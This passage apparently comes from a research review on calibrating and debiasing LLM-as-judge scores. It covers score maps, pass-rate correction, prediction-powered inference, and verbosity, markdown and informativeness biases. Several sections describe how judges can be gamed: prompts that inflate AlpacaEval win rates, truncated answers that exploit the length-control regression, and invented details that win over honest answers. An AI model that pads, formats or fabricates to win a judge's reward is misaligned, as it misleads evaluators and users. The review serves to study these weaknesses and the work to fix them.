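Isotonic regression brought individual scores closer to people's but made the overall distribution less like theirs. Quantile matching also had a slightly smaller error, which we would not expect from the eight-story example. This may be because the study measured absolute error, while both regressions minimise squared error. Isotonic regression matched the human score exactly a little more often (57% against 55%), so the differences in accuracy on individual answers are small.

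*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct the scores of three judges on four criteria. It fitted a separate curve for each judge on each criterion, using 300 expert-panel scores of models' diagnoses and 30 of the hospital ward's own. The corrections raised the judges' scores to the experts' average level but also narrowed their range, because no score could exceed 5.

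*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* set out to match the distribution of human scores. Its judges scored recorded conversations between strangers, and the human scores came from the participants' own survey answers. With 32 randomly chosen conversations, matching the mean and spread cut the average distance between the judges' distributions and the human one from 0.70 to 0.51. Fitting an ordinary least-squares line increased it to 0.77. The slope of such a line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, and no judge in the study had a rank correlation above 0.32 with the human scores. The corrected scores would therefore have at most about a third of the spread of the human scores. The line is a poor way to match a distribution, but it could still give the best guess for a single conversation.

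### How many labels?

The conversation study recommends 32 labels. It also provides a fixed set of 32 conversations, chosen by comparing 1,000 candidate sets, which reduced the distance to 0.48. That search needed human scores for far more than 32 conversations, so a developer starting a new task would have to use a random sample instead.

Other evidence favours a larger sample. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted straight-line corrections 500 times at each of several sample sizes. With fewer than about 40 labels, the range of likely gains included zero. Showing the judge the same rated examples in its prompt worked better. Subasic and colleagues found that the error after 100 labels was typically about 9% above the lowest reached in the same run, and 5–6% above it after 200.

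If the gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 32 labels determine the average gap to within about 0.7 points, and 100 labels to within about 0.4. A method that also estimates how the gap varies with the judge's score needs more labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that with 100 labels, a straight-line correction reproduced the distribution of human scores better than a flexible one, and the two were about equally accurate on individual answers. With 1,500 labels, the flexible method was better on every measure.

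More labels do not help if a single map from judge scores to human scores has to cover different tasks. None of the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own scoring criteria. An 8 may be two points too high under one set of criteria and about right under another. They recommend fitting a separate map for each task or criterion. Each fit takes milliseconds once the labels exist.

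### Adding the judge's explanation

All these maps use only the score, so they correct every 8 by the same amount. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, also used the judge's written explanation. They converted it into a list of numbers (an embedding) and fitted a linear regression that predicts the human score from the embedding and the judge's score. Two answers that the judge scored 8 can then get different corrected scores, for example if one explanation mentions a factual error.

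| What people rated | Judge | Labels | Squared error, before and after | Spearman correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1–7 | Prometheus 7B | 859 | 6.35, 2.63 | 0.315, 0.292 |
| Summaries, 1–7 | Llama 3.1 8B | 859 | 4.70, 2.70 | 0.212, 0.176 |
| Chatbot replies, 1–5 | Prometheus 7B | 2,030 | 2.23, 1.43 | 0.152, 0.244 |
| Chatbot replies, 1–5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,030 | 2.19, 1.37 | 0.186, 0.243 |

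The regression lowered the error in every case, but it improved the ranking only for chatbot replies. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), the journal version, therefore claims consistent gains only on the measures the regressions optimise.

Most of the improvement on summaries probably came from matching the average human score. The corrected Prometheus scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with human scores, and a calibrated predictor with that correlation explains only about 10% (0.32²) of the variance in human scores. Giving every summary the human average would therefore produce a squared error of about 2.9, close to the corrected scores' 2.63 and far below the raw judge's 6.35. This would also explain why the method beat the raw judges with only 86 labels, since an average takes few labels to estimate.

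By contrast, an uncorrected Llama 3.1 70B had a squared error of 5.14 on the same summaries but a rank correlation of 0.476. The larger judge is therefore the better choice for picking the best summary, even though its scores are much further from human scores.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* describes another correction that uses more than the judge's score. Its statistical model attributes the gap between judge and human scores to measured features. If length is one of them, the model can correct the scores of long and short answers differently, even when the judge scored them the same.

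### Correcting a pass rate

A developer can estimate what share of a chatbot's answers are good without correcting each of the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let θ be the true share of good answers. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The share it passes overall is then expected to be

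p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

Solving for θ gives θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6. If the judge passes 66% of the answers, the true share is 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%.

The raw and true rates are equal when θ = 0.3 + 0.6θ, or θ = 75%. Below that, the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly rejects, so the raw rate is too high. Above it, the raw rate is too low. A chatbot with 40% good answers appears to have 54%, and one with 90% appears to have 84%, so the difference between them shrinks from 50 points to 30.

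In general, if q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad answers that it rejects,

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The formula fails if the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, because the denominator is then 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction.

The method also works with more than two verdicts, but it then needs the probability of each judge score given each human score. A ten-point scale requires estimating 90 separate numbers. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-category scale, then corrected its scores using 200 labels. The judge put 312 of 1,000 items in the "weak accept" category, where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced the count to 265.

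### The human sample sets the margin of error

The developer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels, and mistakes in those estimates carry over into θ. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has seen, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. The first term shrinks as the judge scores more answers, and the other two shrink only with more human labels.

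Suppose the judge in the example passes 66% of 10,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones. Using only the first term, the developer would report 60% plus or minus 1.5 points. With all three terms, the 95% interval is plus or minus 8.5 points. Having the judge score a million more answers would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 8.4 points.

In simulations with a judge like this one, Lee and colleagues found that intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of θ. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often six chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. The corrected intervals were again reliable but wide, with average widths between 18 and 27 percentage points.

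With intervals that wide, the judge may not be worth using. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot and the developer counted the good ones, the interval would be plus or minus 6.8 points, narrower than the corrected judge's 8.5. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least about 85% accurate before the correction can beat counting, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

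This comparison assumes the developer is testing one chatbot. If the judge makes the same errors on ten chatbots, the developer can use the same 200 labels to correct all ten pass rates, while counting by hand would require 200 new labels for each chatbot.

Evaluators can also use the estimated error rates to make a decision instead of calculating a number. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to build a statistical test with a fixed limit on its false positive rate.

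### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can correct a judge's average numerical score with prediction-powered inference, which takes the average gap between human and judge scores on the answers people scored and adds it to the judge's overall average. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 7.8. People score 100 of them, chosen at random, and their average is 5.6, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 7.7. The gap is 5.6 − 7.7 = −2.1, so the estimated human average for all 10,000 answers is 7.8 − 2.1 = 5.7.

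People's own average was 5.6. The estimate is slightly higher because the judge rated the sample a little below the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain weaker answers. How far to trust that evidence depends on the judge, so the full formula includes a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers) + average of (human score − λ × judge score) on labelled answers.

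With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. With a suitable λ, its variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the human scores alone.

When the judged answers greatly outnumber the labelled ones, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between judge and human scores. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this reduction as an "effective sample size", the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without the judge. For 100 labels, the effective sample size is about 133 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 278 at 0.8. The judge's average error doesn't affect this calculation, so a judge that scores three points too high on average is as useful as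 an accurate one with the same correlation.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used the method at Amazon to evaluate product search in India, where many customers mix Hindi and English. It measured the share of the top four results that were relevant to a query. People and the judge label one product at a time, but the measure applies to a whole query, so the researchers converted the judge's probabilities for single products into an expected score for each query. Because only the top four results count, this calculation covers 16 combinations of relevant and irrelevant products per query, however large the catalogue is.

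The researchers first tested the method on public data with known answers. With 30 labelled queries and no judge, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding 300 queries scored by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.45, about what 50 human-labelled queries would have achieved. Scoring more queries didn't help: the standard error was 3.67 with 3,000, and for 60,000 the paper gives 3.50 in one table and 4.45 in another. They conclude that extra effort is better put into human labels.

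They then compared two ways of rewriting customers' queries, using 100 queries that experts labelled in two hours and 8,400 that only the judge scored. On a strict definition of relevance, the corrected estimate put the simpler rewriting method 0.9 points ahead, while the judge's own probabilities put it 0.2 points behind. In a live test, the simpler method raised daily sales by 4.07% and the other by 1.74%. The corrected estimate had ranked the methods correctly, but so had the 100 human labels alone, which put the simpler method 2.1 points ahead. Both gaps are small for a sample of 100, so this result is weak evidence that the correction works.

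### When the new answers differ from the labelled ones

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average gap between judge and human scores is the same for the new answers as for the labelled ones. That assumption can fail even when the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose 75% of the labelled answers are good, and the judge again passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It passes 75% overall, so the average gap is zero. Now a new chatbot produces 50% good answers. The judge passes 60% of them, and the estimate stays there because the measured gap was zero. The pass-rate formula gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 50%, which is correct.

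The pass-rate formula assumes that the judge's two error rates stay the same, but they can change too. If the new chatbot writes longer answers and the judge passes 45% of its bad ones instead of 30%, the judge passes 67.5% of all its answers and the formula corrects this to 62.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then averaging the corrected results. Each group then needs its own human labels.

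A developer can also cause a mismatch by using earlier results to choose which answers to label. Labelling the cases where two chatbots seem close is a sensible use of people's time, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods assume the choice does not depend on earlier results. It develops a version for rankings that allows the choice to depend on them.

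Maps for single scores have the same weakness. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, warns that absolute scales can drift across prompts, domains and versions of a judge. When Sunkavalli's essay marks fell after a change of model, a map fitted to the old model would have passed the drop on to the corrected marks. The developer has to run each new judge on the labelled answers and fit a new map, but doesn't have to pay for new labels.

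### What the maps leave unrepaired

An increasing map cannot fix a wrong order or split a tie. In the eight-story example, the two stories the judge scored 8 still tie after correction, although readers gave one a 2 and the other a 9. Isotonic regression also adds ties, because it turns both 7 and 8 into 5.75. A developer who needs both a choice and a number should use the raw scores to choose a draft and report that draft's corrected score.

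Putting several judges on the same scale can also make them look more reliable than they are. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* applied maps fitted on conversations between strangers to 200 calls about booking or changing flights, most of them with AI agents. For overall success, the average distance between different judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. Even so, most of the judges did no better than a rule that always picks the shorter of two calls, which identified the call that handled the task better 65% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another 84% of the time.

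The corrected scores can only be as good as the labels. Random disagreement between raters mostly averages out in a regression, but it distorts methods that match the spread of the judge's scores to the spread of the human scores. In the scale comparison described earlier, only about 43% of the variation in one person's scores for chatbot answers came from real differences between the answers. Matching the judge's scores to that person's spread would make them about 1.5 times too wide, even if the judge ranked every answer correctly. Having several people score each answer reduces the problem, but the same budget then covers fewer answers.

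Averaging doesn't resolve lasting disagreements between raters. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a rule settles their disagreements, and they note that subjective tasks may need a distribution of human judgements as the target. If half of all readers would give the lighthouse story a 5 and the other half an 8, a perfectly calibrated judge could give it 6.5, which none of them would choose.

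## Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Some judges still prefer longer answers. In one controlled test, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred padded answers, but GPT-4o did not. On some tasks, judges give longer texts lower scores than they deserve. Studies disagree about how common the preference for length still is, partly because longer answers are often better, which makes bias hard to measure.

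### When is a preference for length a bias?

Verbosity bias is the part of a judge's preference for longer answers that the added content doesn't justify. An answer about treating a burn that also explains when to see a doctor is longer and more useful, so a judge should prefer it. Counting how often a judge picks the longer answer therefore can't isolate the bias. If a judge picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs and careful readers would too, the judge may have no bias, but if those readers would pick it in only half, the judge picks it too often.

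Length can also signal a worse answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models used more words when they were uncertain, and their wordy answers were often less accurate.

Excess length is easy to measure for simple questions. Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 prompts, such as a question about the capital of Australia, and counted every further character as excess. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a story about a lighthouse, have no shortest sufficient answer, so researchers who study judges on these tasks compare the judges with people, adjust for length statistically, or write pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content.

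### The first findings

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues listed verbosity bias as a weakness of language-model judges, and Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right.

AlpacaEval uses a judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's. Its designers knew that the judge preferred longer answers but at first left this alone, because people showed a similar preference on their data. Then developers began competing for places on the leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit the judge. They told models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while still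 giving all the necessary information, and measured how often each model beat GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Raw win rate: verbose | Normal | Concise | Length-controlled: verbose | Normal | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
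| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50% to 64%, and a different sentence lowered it to 23%, with no change to the model itself.

### Setting the length term to zero

The right half of the table comes from a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts on 805 instructions:

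P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ].

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. In the middle term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the size of the length effect. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each extra sentence adds less than the one before. The last term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of each instruction, which may affect the two models differently.

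To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the probabilities over all instructions. If a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 and the model wins 65% of comparisons. It wins 68% at two standard deviations, and 50% when the length term is set to zero.

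The correction moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes fairly short answers, up 20 places on the leaderboard and moved three open models with long answers down eight places each. The leaderboard's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.07).

The prompts still had some effect after the correction. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise lowered its score by eight points, while telling it to be verbose raised it by less than two. The concise answers may have left out things that mattered, or the correction may be incomplete, and this test can't show which.

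### What the extra length contains

Because φ measures everything that comes with length, the correction removes useful detail along with padding. To separate what a judge likes about long answers, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) assume in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of two parts. The first, desirability, covers correctness, consistency and politeness, and doesn't depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with a form of entropy. It normally grows with length, but repeating the same text doesn't increase it.

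The researchers tested each part by changing GPT-4's answers and having GPT-4 compare them with its ordinary ones. Repeating the same answer three times in a row added length but no information, and the result won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. When they asked for more detail without harming desirability, the answers won more often than ordinary ones, while concise answers won less often.

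GPT-4 penalised plain repetition, so it wasn't rewarding length for its own sake. These experiments support the claim that both parts matter, but they don't establish the researchers' assumption that the parts simply add together.

Hu and colleagues also had people judge the same comparisons. The length-matched columns of the next table compare each tested answer with a reference answer of about the same length. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words up to 1,000.

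| GPT-4's instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched | Judge, length-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points when people judged and by 50 when GPT-4 judged without length correction. On this evidence, GPT-4 favored detail about as much as people did. After correcting for length, the win rate rose by only 19 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that such after-the-fact correction is unreliable.

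That criticism is partly unfair. The length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if both answers were equally long, so it is better compared with people's verdicts on length-matched answers. It differs from those by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, while the raw judge's rate differs by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3. The comparison is rough because the opposing answers were different. Still, the length-controlled rate seems to be a better estimate than the raw rate of preference at equal length, and to mislead anyone who reads it as the share of people who would prefer the answer.

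People can overvalue length too, so their verdicts don't prove that the extra detail was worth reading.

### Padded answers and truncated answers

The judges in those studies date from 2023 and 2024. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five later judges on pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, then a longer version that added no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie or slightly prefer the short version. The verbosity score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. If there were no ties, a score of 0.44 would mean the judge preferred the longer answer 72% of the time.

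A judge could get a low score simply by marking down long answers. To control for this, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length, stopping at the end of a sentence, so that the longer version was better.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version of a padded pair | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
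| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not favour padded answers but almost always chose complete answers over truncated ones, so their verdicts seem to follow content rather than length. The truncated pairs are less informative for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that looked only at length would also choose the complete answer.

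With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to about ±0.28, depending on how often the judge calls a tie. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is borderline. Claude's score of −0.12, a difference of six pairs, is weak evidence that it prefers short answers.

Another flaw is that the "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the longer answer in each was the original, not a padded one. The test still measures a preference for length between answers with similar content, but it isolates the effect of padding less well than its design suggests.

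### Markdown matters more than padding

In Soumik's study, the preference for formatting was at least about as strong as the preference for length for all five judges, and for four of them it was among the strongest effects measured. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and bullet points, and showed each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, which means it nearly always chose the formatted version.

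Formatting can make an answer easier to use, so this preference should be compared with people's, just as the preference for length should. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs without knowing which version would come first. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 97% of the same pairs, Claude for 83% and GPT-4o for 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, so the choice was close to arbitrary for them. Two readers are very few, and one of them designed the study, but even the top of the margin of error for people, about 70%, is far below Gemini's 97%.

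The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for maths questions. For creative writing, Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to 0, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each figure is based on ten pairs. Markdown may therefore do little to inflate the scores of stories, but a developer who compares technical explanations could mistake bullet points for quality.

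### Why did a larger study find almost nothing?

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias in 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They correlated the difference in length, len(A) − len(B), with the judge's verdict. Every correlation was between 0.0004 and 0.0103, practically zero. They conclude that verbosity bias has become much less of a practical concern, but warn that they tested only one prompt and one way of measuring length.

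All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. Llama 3.3, which had the strongest preference for longer answers in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards shorter answers, had the highest correlation of the five, at 0.0035.

Both results could be right, because the pairs were very different. Soumik's answers had nearly the same content, so there was little besides length to affect the verdict. MT-Bench answers come from different chatbots and also differ in accuracy, relevance and other ways. A judge that favours padding when two answers are otherwise equal may seldom be given such a pair. Correlation also measures how much of the variation in verdicts follows length, which can be small even if the judge strongly prefers longer answers in close cases.

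*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear example of this difference. The study tested Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model, which is a model trained to give scores directly and often used in place of a prompted judge. It scored answers lower when the researchers made them wordier, but across a broad collection of ordinary answers, its scores rose with length (Spearman correlation of 0.267).

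That example also makes the correlations in the larger study look surprisingly low. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with length. Even if there were no relationship, a sample of 2,391 pairs would produce chance correlations of about 0.02 (1/√2,391). A single judge's correlation would be larger than 0.0103, positive or negative, about 60% of the time, but none of the 21 judges' correlations were. This is odd, even though the judges' results aren't independent, since they all judged the same pairs and often agreed.

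One possible explanation is how the study combined its verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, and the paper doesn't explain how the two verdicts entered the correlation. Suppose answer A is 300 words longer than answer B, and the judge picks A both times. In the first order, the length difference (first answer minus second) is +300 and the first answer wins. In the second order, the difference is −300 and the second answer wins. Both verdicts then count as evidence that the judge prefers longer answers. But if the program translated the second verdict back to "A wins" and left the length difference at −300, the two verdicts would cancel out. Every judge that gave consistent verdicts would then have a correlation near zero, however strongly it preferred long answers.

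There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to recalculate the correlations from the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release, before treating verbosity bias as solved.

### Scores that fall with length

In 2024, Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Developers of some newer reward models selected training data to remove this preference, but developers who know about verbosity bias can also overcorrect it.

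Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on primary-school maths problems. Each problem had three answers: a correct one (about 171 words on average), an incorrect one (about 184) and a wordier correct one (about 477). A model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did little better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually scored the long correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one less often when the correct answer was long.

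Prompted judges can also penalise length, depending on the task. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how judges score translations without a reference. They took passages that professional translators had corrected, treated them as free of errors, and lengthened each from one segment (a sentence or two) to five. The scores should have stayed the same, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge they fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100 across ten languages. A minor error takes off four points on this scale, so the largest drop equals about two minor errors.

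The judge's instructions may explain why some judges favor longer text and others favor shorter text. Translation judges usually subtract points for each error, and a longer text gives them more places to report one. Judges of chatbot answers usually look for helpfulness and detail, which longer answers have more of. Zhang and colleagues traced the length penalty in a specially trained scoring model to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors, but they didn't establish the cause in Gemini.

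### Detailed but wrong

A judge can prefer an answer because it seems informative, even when it is no longer than the other answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one case, the model was asked to judge two answers about the name of a park. One correctly explained that the image doesn't show the name, and the other invented a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, recognised that the image didn't show one.

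To measure this informativeness bias, the researchers had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. Difficulty alone can't explain the lower figure, because guessing would have given 50%.

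The bias is related to length but distinct from it. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two groups was 59 points, and it was still 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length. Across four judges and two test sets, gaps of 26 to 45.5 points remained after matching for length.

These judges also made little use of the image, as removing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point on one of the test sets. A judge that ignores its main evidence must rely mostly on how the answers read. Text-only judges may be less vulnerable on questions they can check, but they have a similar problem when scoring a medical or historical answer they can't verify.

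### Which remedies work?

Changing the judge's prompt is the easiest remedy, but in Soumik's tests it shifted the judges' scores toward longer answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on the padded pairs from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a list of criteria and running each pair in both orders brought them to +0.28 and +0.14, and raised Llama's score from +0.44 to +0.56. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have encouraged the judges to reward longer answers.

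The same combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a prompt can improve a judge overall while making its verbosity bias worse. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. A developer can avoid this bias more reliably by removing the formatting before judging, unless formatting is part of what people will value.

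None of these prompts simply told the judge to ignore length. Zou and colleagues argue that such an instruction can't fix informativeness bias, since a judge can ignore length and still reward invented details. In their method, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into a reference, and compares each answer with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. A reference written without looking at the two answers lowered accuracy slightly, because the judge rejected correct details that the reference lacked. The method roughly doubled the running time of one judge, and it left a gap of 44.8 points between the two groups of pairs.

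In the study by Hu and colleagues, length matching gave the closest agreement with people, within about one point in all three rows of their table. It needs a reference answer in every length band, so it suits a fixed test set better than a stream of new prompts. It also fails to detect when both answers are too long. If the best reply is 50 words, a judge that compares an 800-word reply with an 800-word reference won't penalise the model for the extra 750 words.

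Regression control works on verdicts that the developer already has, but a model can exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the short length and removed them, which raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

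A developer with access to a reward model's activations can try to remove the length signal inside the model. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for long correct answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

h − (p · h) p.

This removes the part of h that lies along p. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The five models' average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method can correct a penalty on length as well as a preference for it.

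Another option is to have a second model check verdicts for signs of bias. Soumik mentions one such detector, by Yang and colleagues (2025), which reasons about a judgment before anyone relies on it. As with every other remedy here, the difficulty is deciding whether the extra text was padding or something the reader needed.

Human labels can show how much of a judge's preference for long answers is bias on a particular task. Suppose a judge scores long answers 1.5 points higher than short ones on average, and people scoring the same answers rate the long ones 1 point higher. Only 0.5 points of the judge's preference is bias. A developer who subtracted all 1.5 points would be assuming that length is worth nothing, and would score long answers a point too low relative to short ones. When choosing among drafts, the developer would then start discarding useful detail.

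## How far can a judge's verdict be trusted, and how can it be checked?

A judge's verdict is most trustworthy when a question has a right answer and the judge either knows that answer or has it in the prompt. It is least trustworthy when experts disagree, such as about which of two research proposals is better. A judge's accuracy on a published benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new task, so a developer has to compare its verdicts on that task with at least some human labels.

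### Preference labels and correctness labels

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench's labels are people's preferences between chatbot answers. JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as maths and coding, and its labels mark which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The table gives Cohen's kappa for seven of the judges.

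| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 |

All 21 judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the kappa of OpenAI's judges nearly doubled on JudgeBench but hardly improved on MT-Bench, so a developer who looked only at MT-Bench would miss the gain. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

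People disagree about which chatbot answer they like, so even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would contradict many individual votes. This limits how far a better judge can outscore the others on preference labels. Correctness labels don't have this limit, but they test a different skill, and a high score on JudgeBench doesn't show that a judge can recognise a good story. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the newer models' built-in reasoning, and those models might do better with it.

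### Does chance explain the gap between agreement and kappa?

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, yet its kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues found gaps of 34 to 41 points for every judge and attribute them to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels (A wins, B wins or a tie). But with three equally common labels, the formula gives

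κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.77.

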